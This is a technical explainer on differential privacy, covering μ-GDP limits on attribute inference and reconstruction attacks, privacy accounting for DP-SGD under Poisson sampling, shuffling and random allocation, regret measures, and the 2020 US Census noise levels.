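Membership is often not what an attacker most wants to know. Someone may already know that a person is a patient and want to learn the diagnosis. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, proved that the trade-off function also limits attacks on a record's contents. They considered three kinds:

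- In *attribute inference*, the attacker guesses one property of a record, such as a diagnosis or home district.
- In *data reconstruction*, the attacker guesses the whole record, and succeeds if the guess is within a chosen distance of the truth.
- In *singling out*, the attacker writes a description that fits the target record and no other record in the data, such as "a Colombian woman over 60 who is fluent in Mandarin". Singling someone out is a necessary step towards re-identifying them, but the attacker still has to connect the description to a name.

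The attacker knows the mechanism and every other record, as in membership inference, but does not know the target record. Instead, the attacker has a probability distribution over what it might be. The *baseline* is the highest success rate the attacker could reach from this distribution alone, without seeing the release. For all three attacks, Kulynych and colleagues showed that

success rate ≤ 1 − f(baseline),

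where f is the mechanism's trade-off function. Under μ-GDP this becomes

success rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(baseline) + μ).

This is the limit on the TPR with the baseline in place of the FPR, so the first table in this section applies to these attacks too. If a patient is equally likely to live in any of ten districts, the baseline is 10%. After a release with μ = 0.5, an attacker can name the right district at most 21.7% of the time, and with μ = 2 at most 76.4%. For a four-digit code, the baseline is 0.01% and the limits are 0.064% and 4.3%.

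The proof applies the definition of f-DP to the event that the attacker guesses correctly. When the mechanism runs without a particular possible target record, the attacker's guess still fits that record by chance with some probability a. Adding the record to the data raises this probability to at most 1 − f(a). Because 1 − f is concave, the average of these limits over all possible target records is at most the limit at the average a. The average a cannot exceed the baseline, because an output produced without the target contains no information about it.

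This argument compares the dataset that includes the target to the same dataset without it, so μ for adding or removing a record is enough. That is useful for clipped gradients, where μ for replacing a record is twice as large.

The largest possible increase over the baseline is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, the same as the membership advantage, and it occurs when the baseline is Φ(−μ/2). For μ = 0.5, a release can raise the success rate of an attack on a single record by at most about 20 percentage points, from 40.1% to 59.9%.

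### When the general limit is exact, and when it is too high

Kulynych and colleagues conjectured that some attack reaches their limit exactly, and an attack on a simple noisy sum does. Suppose each person contributes −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the Gaussian noise added to the sum has a standard deviation of 2. For adding or removing a record, μ is 0.5, so with a baseline of 50% the limit is Φ(0.5), or 69.1%. Before noise is added, the target's two possible values give sums that are 2 apart. The best attacker picks whichever of these is nearer to the noisy sum and is right with probability Φ(0.5), which equals the limit.

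The 69.1% limit is too high for the clinic's count. A patient contributes either 0 or 1, which are only 1 apart. If both values are equally likely, the best attacker guesses the diagnosis correctly 59.9% of the time.

Kulynych and colleagues therefore gave a tighter limit for attributes with two possible values. Let p be the share of people who have the condition, with p no greater than a half. An attacker who always guesses "no" is right with probability 1 − p. It pays to guess "yes" only when the output's likelihood ratio is above (1 − p)/p. This is the same event that determines δ at ε = ln((1 − p)/p), so the best possible accuracy is

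1 − p + p · δ(ln((1 − p)/p)).

Here, δ(ε) must be the privacy profile for replacing a record. When p is 1%, always guessing "no" gives an accuracy of 99%. With μ = 2, an attacker who sees the release can reach at most 99.05%, and with μ = 1 the increase is less than one part in ten million.

These tiny increases can give a false sense of security. Kulynych and colleagues examined the state-level data from the 2020 US Census, which has ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. For an attacker trying to infer a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people, they put the gain over the baseline at less than 0.001 percentage points, but their upper limit for any attack on a record was 52 points. An earlier analysis based on Rényi divergence had put that limit at 73 points, and a standard analysis based on ε and δ had put it at more than 99.

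That last figure is so small mainly because answering "no" for everyone is already right 99.99% of the time. It doesn't mean that people with the disease are equally hard to find. A Gaussian curve with a maximum gain of 52 points has a μ of about 1.41. At an FPR of 0.01%, an attacker could detect about 1% of people with the disease, and a "yes" would raise the probability of disease from 0.01% to about 1%. For a rare and sensitive condition, the TPR at a low FPR is more informative than overall accuracy.

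### How much the new limit improves on earlier ones

An earlier limit on reconstruction used ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated DP. In the formula that Kulynych and colleagues used for comparison, the success rate is at most

exp(−(√ln(1/baseline) − √ρ)²).

For a baseline of 10%, the older formula gives 26% at μ = 0.5, 52% at μ = 1 and 99% at μ = 2. The newer formula, the trade-off function, gives 22%, 39% and 76% for the same values of μ.

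When Kulynych and colleagues trained a language model to classify the sentiment of text, the tighter calculation let them add about 20% less noise for the same maximum risk. With an attack's gain limited to 15 percentage points, this raised the model's accuracy from 52% to 70%.

The older limit on singling out was n(e^ε · w + δ), where n is the number of records and w is the probability that a random person fits the description. With 1,000 records and a description that fits one person in 5,000, this limit exceeds 100% once ε is above 1.6. The limit from the trade-off function is still informative at ε = 10. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001 has μ = 2, and the description fits the target at most 6.2% of the time.

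The older limit applies to an attacker who knows only the distribution that the records come from and tries to single out anyone in the data. The newer limit applies to an attacker who knows every record except the target's. Surprisingly, the better-informed attacker has the lower limit, and Kulynych and colleagues suspect that the older proof is loose.

### Choosing a realistic baseline

An attack's success rate means little without a baseline. If 90% of a clinic's patients live in one town, an attacker who names that town for everyone will be right 90% of the time, even if the clinic publishes nothing. Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and Strufe (2024), in *Analysis and Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy*, criticise an established measure of reconstruction risk for counting a correct guess as a success even when it comes from general knowledge of the population. They propose subtracting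 the attacker's success rate on records from the same population that were not in the data, so that an attack that works equally well on participants and non-participants scores zero. Kulynych and colleagues showed that their own limit also holds with this kind of baseline, provided that μ covers replacing one record with another.

An assumed baseline can also be too low. Suppose an organisation plans a release with μ = 1 and assumes that, without the release, attackers can guess a certain attribute correctly only 0.1% of the time. It could report that the release raises their success rate to at most 1.8%. But if an attacker can use public records to narrow the possibilities to ten equally likely values, the baseline is 10% and the limit is 38.9%.

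Kulynych and colleagues illustrate the choice with a medical dataset that contains patients' HIV status. A "marketer" with no particular target might guess from how common HIV is in the population. A "journalist" investigating one patient could also use public information such as the patient's age and sex, which may give a higher baseline. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make a release look safer than it is by reporting the risk for an unrealistically weak attacker. For a public release, where nobody can know who will attack or what the attacker already knows, they recommend the limit that holds for every baseline, 2Φ(μ/2) − 1. At μ = 1, that is an increase of up to 38 percentage points over the baseline.

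## How is μ computed for a model trained with noisy gradients?

The reliable way is to calculate the trade-off function of the whole training run numerically and then find the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve does not rise above it. There is also a quick estimate,

μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/z²) − 1)),

where q is the sampling rate (the chance that a given record is used in a given step), T is the number of steps and z is the noise multiplier. The estimate can be too low, so it isn't a guarantee.

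Random sampling makes the calculation hard. If every step used the full dataset, the composition rule would give μ = √T/z exactly. Sampling greatly reduces the privacy loss from each step, but it also changes the shape of the trade-off function.

### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) trains a model by adjusting its weights in many small steps. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, analysed a version in which each step has four parts:

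1. Sample a batch. The software includes each record independently with probability q, a scheme called *Poisson sampling*, so the size of the batch varies.
2. Clip. The software computes a gradient for each record in the batch and shortens any gradient longer than C to length C.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to each coordinate of the sum.
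4. Divide the noisy sum by the batch size and move the weights by a small multiple of the result.

The expected batch size is a fixed public number, so dividing the noisy gradient sum by it is post-processing and does not weaken the privacy guarantee. The same applies to optimisers such as Adam, which combine the noisy gradients of several steps before updating the weights.

If a record is certain to be in the batch, adding or removing it moves the sum by at most C, and the step is a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1/z. The analysis assumes that the attacker sees the noisy result of every step, even if the developer publishes only the final model.

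### What sampling does to the trade-off function

A record that isn't in the batch has no effect on that step, and the attacker doesn't know which records are in the batch. Suppose the clinic counts each patient with the diagnosis only with probability 10%, adds noise with standard deviation 2 as before, and faces an attacker who knows which of the other patients it counted. After subtracting those patients, the attacker has either pure noise, or noise plus a 10% chance of an extra 1. With a cut-off at 3, the FPR is still 6.7%. The TPR falls from 15.9% to

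0.9 × 6.7% + 0.1 × 15.9% = 7.6%.

In general, if f is the trade-off function of a step that certainly uses the record, the sampled step has the trade-off function

q · f(α) + (1 − q)(1 − α).

This curve is a weighted average of f and the straight line for blind guessing. For an attacker who tries to prove that the record is absent, the curve is the mirror image of this one, so the guarantee for the step must lie on or below both.

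The average of a Gaussian curve and a straight line is not a Gaussian curve, as the table shows for the sampled count. The table's last column gives the μ of the Gaussian curve that passes through each point.

| FPR | Highest TPR, patient always counted | Highest TPR, patient counted with probability 10% | μ that matches the sampled count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.7% | 11.2% | 0.064 |
| 1% | 3.4% | 1.24% | 0.081 |
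| 0.1% | 0.48% | 0.138% | 0.097 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0011% | 0.0002% | 0.14 |

Here μ rises as the FPR falls, because an extreme output is strong evidence that the patient was counted. A Gaussian curve would give the same μ in every row. As the FPR approaches zero, μ climbs back to 0.5. So μ = 1/z is the smallest value that is valid at every FPR for a sampled step, but it ignores nearly all of the benefit of sampling. Using it for every step would give a total of √T/z, the same as without sampling.

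The older parameters, ε and δ, also lose information under sampling. For a sampling rate q, the standard rule turns an (ε, δ) guarantee into one with ε′ = ln(1 − q + qe^ε) and δ′ = qδ. With the clinic's pair (1, 0.0069) and a 10% sampling rate, that gives (0.159, 0.00069). Dong and colleagues proved that the trade-off function of a sampled step is higher than this pair implies, and the difference accumulates over thousands of steps.

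### Why many small losses give a Gaussian curve

Privacy losses add up across steps because the likelihood ratio of the whole run is the product of the steps' likelihood ratios. In a typical run, each step's loss is small and random. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many small independent random quantities is close to normal, whatever their individual distributions.

If the privacy loss is normally distributed, the trade-off function is Gaussian. The privacy loss is the log of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability density with the record divided by the density without it. This ratio must average 1 when the record is absent. If the loss is normal with variance s², that requires a mean of −s²/2. Testing N(0,1) against N(s,1) gives the same loss distribution, so s alone determines the trade-off function.

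Dong and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for trade-off functions. It covers steps that depend on the results of earlier steps, as gradients do. The theorem considers longer and longer sequences of mechanisms with ever smaller privacy losses, and requires four things as the number of mechanisms grows:

- the sum of their average losses approaches a constant K;
- the largest average loss of any one mechanism approaches zero;
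- the sum of their average squared losses approaches a constant s²;
- the sum of their average cubed losses, ignoring signs, approaches zero.

The trade-off function of the whole sequence then approaches the Gaussian curve with μ = 2K/s, and this μ equals s in all of Dong and colleagues' applications. The second and fourth conditions rule out mechanisms that reveal a lot in a single step, including any mechanism with some chance of revealing the answer with certainty, because its loss is infinite. In a later reply to commentators, Dong and colleagues said that they had not tried hard to weaken the conditions, and they left open which ones are necessary.

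For a finite number of steps, they also proved an error bound. There is a number γ such that the exact trade-off function f satisfies

G_μ(α + γ) − γ ≤ f(α) ≤ G_μ(α − γ) + γ.

The Gaussian curve is accurate to within a shift of γ in both error rates. For n yes-or-no answers with small individual losses, γ is about 0.56/√n. For ten answers that each satisfy pure DP with ε = 0.316, γ is 0.18. The real error is much smaller. Dong and colleagues calculated that the Gaussian curve for this example, which has μ = 1, is within 0.013 of the exact curve.

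However, the bound is of little use at low FPRs. A shift of 0.01 in the FPR hardly matters at 10%, but it makes the bound uninformative at 0.1%. Reducing γ to 0.001 would take about 300,000 yes-or-no answers. The theorem therefore explains why the middle of the curve quickly becomes Gaussian, but it guarantees much less about the ends, where an attacker makes few but confident accusations.

### A formula for μ

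Bu and colleagues applied the theorem to DP-SGD with Poisson sampling. Consider one step, and let x be the noisy sum's position along the target's gradient, measured in noise standard deviations after subtracting the other records' gradients. Without the record, x comes from N(0,1). With it, x comes from N(1/z,1) with probability q and from N(0,1) otherwise. The likelihood ratio is

1 + q(R − 1), where R = exp(x/z − 1/(2z²)).

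When q is small, the privacy loss is roughly q(R − 1). Without the record, R has mean 1 and variance e^(1/z²) − 1, so the loss of one step has variance of about q²(e^(1/z²) − 1). Over T steps the variance is T times as large. Since the variance of a Gaussian privacy loss is μ², taking the square root gives

μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/z²) − 1)).

The formula becomes exact in the limit where T grows, z stays fixed and q√T approaches a constant, so the sampling rate q has to shrink as the run gets longer. With no sampling (q = 1), one step and z = 2, the formula gives μ = 0.533, while the true value is 0.5.

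Bu and colleagues tested the formula on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, with an average batch of 256 images. The table also shows ε from the *moments accountant*, an earlier method based on Rényi divergences. Both values of ε are for δ = 0.00001.

| z | Passes through the data | Test accuracy | μ from the formula | ε from that μ | ε from the moments accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
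| 1.3 | 15 | 95.0% | 0.23 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| 1.1 | 60 | 96.6% | 0.57 | 2.32 | 3.01 |
| 0.7 | 45 | 97.0% | 1.13 | 5.07 | 7.10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 98.0% | 4.78 | 31.12 | 32.40 |

The run in the top row took about 3,500 steps. Without sampling, its μ would have been about 46 instead of 0.23.

The table also shows that privacy falls sharply when z is small. When z is large, e^(1/z²) − 1 is close to 1/z², so μ is roughly q√T/z, and halving the noise roughly doubles μ. At z = 0.5, e^(1/z²) − 1 is 53.6 but 1/z² is 4, so μ is more than three times q√T/z.

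This helps to explain why private training works best with large batches, as several research groups cited in *Subsampling is not Magic* (2024) have observed. The noise in the average gradient is proportional to z/q. Suppose a developer wants μ = 1 after 10,000 steps. By the formula, z = 0.5 allows a sampling rate of 0.14%, z = 1 allows 0.76% and z = 5 allows 5%. Going from z = 0.5 to z = 1 reduces the noise in the average gradient by 64%, and going from z = 1 to z = 5 reduces it by 23%. Larger batches require more computation, since each step processes more records.

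### When the formula understates the loss

Borja Balle, one of the commentators on Dong and colleagues' paper, encouraged practitioners to start using the formula for DP-SGD. But *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) compared it with a precise calculation and found that it could give an ε well below the true one, while the Rényi method gave an ε well above it. Balle is now among the researchers who recommend a numerical bound instead.

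Their example had a sampling rate of 0.1%, z = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷. After 1,000 steps, the formula gives μ = 0.061, which corresponds to ε = 0.27. A crude attack shows that this ε is too low. The attacker checks each step separately and guesses "present" if any noisy sum lies more than 6.13 noise standard deviations in the direction of the target's gradient. This attack has an FPR of 4.4 in ten million and a TPR of 9.7 in ten million. The inequality TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ then requires ε to be at least 0.68.

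The attack succeeds because the privacy loss of a sampled step is very uneven when z is small. Most steps reveal almost nothing, but the loss is large in the rare cases where a step uses the record and the noise happens to point in the same direction as the record's gradient. A normal distribution with the same variance gives these cases far too low a probability.

An attack that identifies one member in a million hardly changes the TPR at an FPR of 10%, and Bu and colleagues found the approximation very accurate for their MNIST runs. However, δ is meant to cover such rare events, so an ε calculated from the formula at a very small δ can be badly wrong.

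*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes one way to repair the approximation. The *saddle-point accountant* reweights the distribution of the privacy loss (a step called tilting) before applying the central limit theorem. Most current software avoids the normal approximation altogether.

### Adding up the losses numerically

An *accountant* is software that calculates the combined privacy loss of many steps. Gopi and colleagues' accountant starts with the distribution of the loss for a single step, which has a known formula that depends only on q and z. It cuts off the extreme ends of this distribution and rounds the rest to an evenly spaced grid. The distribution of a sum of independent losses is the *convolution* of their distributions, which the fast Fourier transform calculates efficiently even for thousands of steps. The resulting distribution gives δ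 for every ε.

Rounding introduces an error at each step. In the worst case, 2,000 errors of up to one grid spacing add up to 2,000 spacings. Gopi and colleagues shift the rounded distribution so that its mean stays correct. The errors then partly cancel, and their total stays below about 310 spacings except with a probability of one in ten billion, so the grid can be much coarser. The computing time for T identical steps grows roughly with √T, compared with T^1.5 for the best earlier method. In Gopi and colleagues' tests, the implementation of that earlier method became unstable beyond 2,000 steps.

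The accountant returns upper and lower limits on δ. Gopi and colleagues checked it by running it without sampling, where the formula for a Gaussian mechanism gives δ exactly. The exact value lay between the two limits.

Gomez and colleagues turned this kind of output into a value of μ. They start from an accountant whose trade-off function consists of straight segments joined at breakpoints (αᵢ, βᵢ), where αᵢ is an FPR and βᵢ the corresponding FNR. For each breakpoint, they calculate the μ of the Gaussian curve that passes through it and keep the largest:

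μ = max over i of Φ⁻¹(1 − αᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(βᵢ).

For example, a breakpoint with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 39% gives 1.28 + 0.28 = 1.56. Only the breakpoints need checking, because the Gaussian curve for the largest value lies on or below all of them and, since it is convex, also lies below the straight segments between them. Finding the maximum takes microseconds. The accountant's rounding overstates the privacy loss, so μ comes out slightly too large.

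The bound is valid at every FPR that the accountant resolves, but it can't hold all the way down to zero, because of the behaviour in the table for the sampled count. Training has a tiny chance of using the target record at every step, and at extremely low FPRs this possibility dominates, so no μ below √T/z is enough. For the run in the next example, μ would have to be at least 4.76 instead of 1.57. However, the required μ stays below 1.6 down to an FPR of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the exception has no practical importance there.

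### A worked example

Gomez and colleagues applied this method to the image classifier mentioned earlier, for which the TPR is at most 61% at an FPR of 10%. Its developers trained a 40-layer network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Training ran for 2,000 steps with z = 9.4 and an average batch of 16,384 images. The model reached 81.4% accuracy, with a reported guarantee of ε = 8 at δ = 0.00001.

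The sampling rate is q = 16,384/50,000 = 0.328, and 1/z² is 0.01132, so the formula gives

μ ≈ 0.328 × √(2,000 × 0.01138) = 1.56.

The numerical bound is 1.57. The two agree closely because z is large, so no single step can reveal much even if it uses the target. A curve with μ = 1.57 is also almost identical to the exact trade-off function, with a regret (the loss from reporting μ instead of the exact function) of about 0.001.

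The table compares what different methods imply about an attack with an FPR of 10%.

| What the reader knows | μ | Highest TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and number of steps, with sampling ignored | 4.76 | 99.97% |
| The approximate formula | 1.56 | 61% |
| The numerical bound | 1.57 | 61% |
| Only ε = 7.45 at δ = 0.00001 | None | 99.95% |

The last row uses the ε that matches μ = 1.57, and this ε is a little below the developers' figure of 8. Even μ = 1.57 is a weak guarantee, since an attack with a false positive rate of 1% could identify up to 22% of members.

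These values are for adding or removing a record. For replacing one, μ is at most twice as large, or 3.14.

In a separate table of published image classifiers, Gomez and colleagues list this model under μ = 1.3, which conflicts with their own calculation. Their conversion table gives μ = 1.67 for a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 0.00001. Some of the other classifiers were trained on the larger ImageNet collection and have ε = 8 at δ = 0.0000008, for which the exact formula gives μ = 1.52. A single μ can't be right for the whole ε = 8 column because the models have different values of δ.

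### Shuffled batches

All of these calculations assume Poisson sampling, but training code often shuffles the dataset at the start of each pass (an *epoch*) and cuts it into batches of equal size. Poisson sampling needs random access to the records, which is slow when the data do not fit in memory, and its varying batch sizes are awkward for standard software. Ertan and van Dijk say that most practical implementations of DP-SGD shuffle their data but report privacy parameters calculated for Poisson sampling. The Opacus library, however, switches to Poisson sampling by default, according to *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026).

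Poisson sampling and shuffling protect a record differently. If Poisson sampling uses each record once per epoch on average, it has about a 37% chance of skipping a given record in an epoch, whereas shuffling always uses it exactly once. Shuffling also makes the steps dependent, since a record in one batch can't be in another in the same epoch, so an accountant can't simply add up their losses. Earlier work that Ertan and van Dijk review found that the provable guarantee can be weaker for shuffling than for Poisson sampling. A μ calculated for Poisson sampling is therefore not a valid guarantee for a model trained on shuffled batches.

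Ertan and van Dijk proved a limit on how little noise can work. For one epoch of M shuffled batches, either z is at least

1/√(2 ln M),

or an attacker can reach an advantage of at least ½(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)), which is about 45% when M is 1,000. (They state the result as a distance on the graph of the trade-off function, which is the advantage divided by √2.)

The attack behind this result uses only the largest of the M noisy observations. Among M draws of pure noise, the largest is typically around √(2 ln M) standard deviations, or 3.7 for 1,000 batches. The target's gradient raises one observation by 1/z standard deviations. If 1/z is more than 3.7, the batch with the target stands out about half the time. More batches make the target harder to detect, but the threshold for z falls very slowly, from 0.27 for 1,000 batches to 0.19 for a million.

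All of the MNIST runs above had more noise than this, so the threshold alone doesn't show that typical training is unsafe. But the threshold applies to a single epoch, and exceeding it doesn't guarantee privacy. The noise in the run with z = 0.5 and 100 epochs would be far above the threshold, yet the run's μ under Poisson sampling is 4.78. Ertan and van Dijk showed that Poisson sampling has the same kind of limit, up to a constant factor. In their experiments, even noise at the threshold substantially reduced accuracy.

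An upper limit on the risk is harder to prove for shuffling, so recent work has turned to *random allocation*, which assigns each record independently to one of the M batches in an epoch. As with shuffling, training uses every record once per epoch, but the batch sizes vary. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) derives an explicit formula for how far the trade-off function can fall below blind guessing after one epoch. The formula's conditions can hold only if z is at least √(3/ln M).

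| Batches per epoch (M) | z below which an attacker has a large advantage | Smallest z for which the explicit guarantee could apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

A z above the value in the last column is necessary but not sufficient. In their example with z = 1, guaranteeing an advantage of at most 1% takes about 1.14 million batches of about ten records each. The formula is also very conservative, since their numerical calculations give an actual advantage of about 0.05% in this example, roughly a twentieth of the 1% bound.

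For many epochs, van Dijk and Ertan proved that the trade-off function approaches a Gaussian curve. If E is the number of epochs, its μ is

√(E/M) · √(e^(1/z²) − 1).

This is the same as the formula for Poisson sampling with q = 1/M and T = EM. In the limit, using each record exactly once per epoch causes no more privacy loss than Poisson sampling. The proof doesn't establish how quickly the curve approaches this limit, so a developer still needs a privacy accountant for a particular run.

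Such accountants have recently become practical. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) presents one that analyses a complete training run in 0.06 seconds, where an earlier method took about an hour. It found the noise needed for ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶ in at most a few minutes instead of several hours. It can also be more precise, and in one test it gave an upper limit on ε of 0.921, against 0.985 from the earlier method.

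These results do not automatically apply to shuffling. Van Dijk and Ertan give a counterexample showing that the worst-case argument behind their bounds fails for shuffled batches. A developer who wants a valid μ can switch to Poisson sampling or use random allocation with an accountant designed for it.

The batch scheme affects μ even without shuffling. In their original paper, Dong and colleagues analysed fixed-size batches drawn at random at each step, under the replacement relation. Their formula gives μ = 0.28 instead of 0.23 for the MNIST run with 15 epochs. They also define the noise multiplier relative to the sensitivity of 2C, so the same z = 1.3 means twice as much noise.

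### Training without sampling

Some training methods avoid the problem by not relying on random sampling. Gomez and colleagues point out that algorithms built only from plain Gaussian mechanisms need no accountant, since μ follows directly from the noise and sensitivity. If training goes through the data once in a fixed order with independent noise at each step, a record affects only one step, and μ = 1/z. With k passes, μ = √k/z.

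Without the privacy benefit of sampling, each step needs much more noise for the same μ. *Correlated noise* methods, the subject of the tutorial by Pillutla and colleagues, recover some of the accuracy lost to the added noise by using later noise to cancel part of the earlier noise.

Consider a run with only two steps, where each record is in one of them. Let the noise be e₁ at the first step and e₂ − ½e₁ at the second, where e₁ and e₂ are independent draws with standard deviation zC. An attacker can add half of the first output to the second, which leaves e₂ as the only noise there. A record used in the first step then shifts the first value by up to C and the second by up to C/2. The combined shift has length C√1.25, so

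μ = √1.25/z = 1.12/z.

A record used in the second step has a μ of only 1/z. Therefore, 1.12/z is exact for the whole run, and the attacker's trade-off function is truly Gaussian.

The model's weights depend on the sum of the two steps. The noise in that sum is ½e₁ + e₂, which has a variance of 1.25(zC)², compared with 2(zC)² for independent noise. To bring μ back to 1/z, the developer has to raise the variances of e₁ and e₂ by 25%. This raises the variance of the noise in the sum to 1.56(zC)², which is still 22% less than with independent noise at the same μ.

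## When does a single μ describe a mechanism badly?

A single μ describes a mechanism badly when the mechanism's trade-off function differs in shape from a Gaussian one. The reported μ still bounds the success of every attack, but it overstates what some attackers can do, and a few mechanisms have no valid finite μ. The overstatement, measured by *regret*, is tiny for many models trained with DP-SGD and larger for simple mechanisms such as a randomised yes-or-no answer.

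### How regret works

Let f be the exact trade-off function and g the one that the reported guarantee implies, such as a Gaussian curve or the straight lines of an (ε, δ) pair. Since the guarantee is valid, g lies on or below f. Now slide f down and to the left, by the same distance κ in both directions, until no part of it is above g. The smallest κ that achieves this is the regret:

regret = min { κ ≥ 0 : f(α + κ) − κ ≤ g(α) for every α },

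where f counts as zero beyond an FPR of 1.

If the clinic reports its count as 0.5-GDP, the two curves coincide and the regret is zero. Suppose it reports only ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001. The two error rates are equal at 40.1% on the exact curve, and at 11.9% at the corner of the curve for this pair. The shift must move the first point to the second, so the regret is 0.282.

Kaissis and colleagues, who introduced the measure, also explained it in terms of an attacker's mistakes. Suppose an attacker believes beforehand that the record is absent with probability π. A test is then wrong with probability π · FPR + (1 − π) · FNR, and the attacker chooses the cut-off that minimizes this error. The regret is the largest gap, over all values of π, between the minimum error calculated from f and the one calculated from g. It is therefore the most by which the summary can understate the attacker's error.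 For the clinic's lone pair, the gap is largest at even odds, where the best attacker is wrong 40.1% of the time but a reader who has only the summary would have to assume 11.9%.

At even odds the lowest error is (1 − advantage)/2, so a gap of 0.01 in the error means a gap of 0.02 in the advantage. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating μ as a practically complete description of the mechanism when the regret is under 0.01, because μ then overstates the advantage by at most two percentage points.

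This threshold is less reassuring at low FPRs. With μ = 1, the highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is 1.8%. A mechanism with a regret of 0.01 could have a true limit of only 0.45%, a quarter as much. In that case μ overstates the risk, which is the safer error, but a direct comparison of the curves is better for anyone interested in rare, confident accusations. Gomez and colleagues compared the curves on logarithmic scales for several training runs and found that they matched closely.

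### What the measurements show

Gomez and colleagues compared several ways of reporting the same two mechanisms: the CIFAR-10 image classifier (z = 9.4, 2,000 training steps) and a count with Laplace noise that satisfies pure DP with ε = 1.

| What the report gives | Regret, image classifier | Regret, Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.10% | 3.70% |
| ε, pure DP | Not available | 3.43% |
| ε at δ = 0.00001 | 21.7% | 3.42% |
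| ρ, concentrated DP | 21.8% | 4.83% |
| Rényi divergences at many orders | 20.8% | 3.38% |

For the classifier, regret can't go much higher than 21.7%, because the best attacker at even odds is wrong roughly 22% of the time, while the single pair implies an error close to zero.

Concentrated DP does no better because its ρ must bound the Rényi divergence at every order. At very high orders, the divergence depends mostly on rare outputs that strongly suggest the record was sampled, so sampling gives almost no benefit. A fully valid ρ is therefore at least T/(2z²) = 11.3, the same as without sampling. A single μ has this weakness too, but only at FPRs far too low to matter for this run.

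The 20.8% regret for the Rényi divergences is partly due to the conversion to error rates. Gomez and colleagues used fast formulas because they found the optimal conversion slow and numerically unstable. For orders above 1, the optimal conversion would put the attacker's error at about 15% at even odds and the regret at about 7%, which is still far above the regret for μ.

μ describes Laplace noise slightly less accurately than ε does. At ε = 1, the smallest valid μ is 1.03, which gives the best attacker's exact error rate, 30.3%, when the record is equally likely to be present or absent. It is least accurate when the attacker starts out 73% sure that the record is absent. The best attacker is then wrong 26.9% of the time, but the Gaussian curve implies 23.2%. ε is exact at 73% and least accurate at even odds.

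Regret was originally designed to compare two mechanisms whose curves cross, and it can also be used that way here. Kaissis and colleagues compared normal noise with σ = 1 and Laplace noise with scale 1, both added to a statistic with sensitivity 1. Choosing Laplace noise over normal noise reduces the attacker's error by at most 0.005, while the opposite choice reduces it by up to 0.034. Neither mechanism is more private against every attacker, but someone who wants to limit the largest possible reduction would choose Laplace noise.

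### When μ fits a training run

Gomez and colleagues calculated the regret for many combinations of noise, steps and sampling rate, and drew a rule of thumb from the results:

If z is at least 2 and training has at least 400 steps, the regret of reporting μ is below 0.01.

The rule applies to Poisson sampling and to adding or removing a record. It summarises runs of 400, 1,000 and 2,000 steps and is not a theorem. A run can also have low regret without meeting the rule. One published classifier had only 250 steps, but its z was 21.1 and its regret was below 0.001. The MNIST runs of Bu and colleagues had thousands of steps but a z of 1.3 or less, so the rule doesn't cover them and a developer would have to calculate their regret.

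With the other settings fixed, more steps or more noise always improved the fit. The fit can be poor for a single sampled step. If the clinic counts each patient with probability 10% and adds noise with σ = 2, the smallest μ valid at every FPR is 0.5, which implies an advantage of 19.7%. The true advantage is 2.0%, so the regret is about 0.089.

The sampling rate q has a less regular effect, and the fit is worst at intermediate values. With q = 1, every step uses the full dataset and the curve is exactly Gaussian. When q is close to zero, training reveals so little that both curves are close to blind guessing. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulated training where the noise and clipping depended on earlier outputs. It uses the same kind of shift as regret to measure how far the privacy loss was from its Gaussian approximation.

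| Sampling rate | Approximate μ | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.015 |
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.026 |
| 80% | 1.42 | 0.015 |
| 95% | 1.45 | 0.005 |

The rule of thumb for regret does not apply to these shifts. Regret is the slack in a valid bound, whereas the shifts are errors in an approximation that can understate the loss.

### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau protected the 2020 census with TopDown, a program that adds noise to tables of counts and then adjusts the results to make them consistent. Decennial census data determine seats in Congress, electoral districts and the distribution of public funds, and *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) calls the system's stakes arguably the highest of any formal privacy system in use.

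*The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private* (Su, Su and Wang, 2024) analyses the noise at eight geographical levels, with ten queries at each. The noise comes from a discrete Gaussian distribution, which follows the bell curve but produces only whole numbers. For simplicity, the paper assumes equal noise for all ten queries at a level. If we treat the noise as normal, the composition rule gives μ = √(10/σ²) for each level.

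| Level | Noise variance σ² | μ | Highest TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 68.49 | 0.38 | 18% |
| State | 5.00 | 1.41 | 55% |
| County | 16.12 | 0.79 | 31% |
| Population estimates area | 10.46 | 0.98 | 38% |
| Tract subset group | 10.46 | 0.98 | 38% |
| Tract subset | 5.76 | 1.32 | 51% |
| Optimised block group | 11.61 | 0.93 | 36% |
| Block | 456.62 | 0.15 | 13% |
| All levels together | | 2.70 | 92% |

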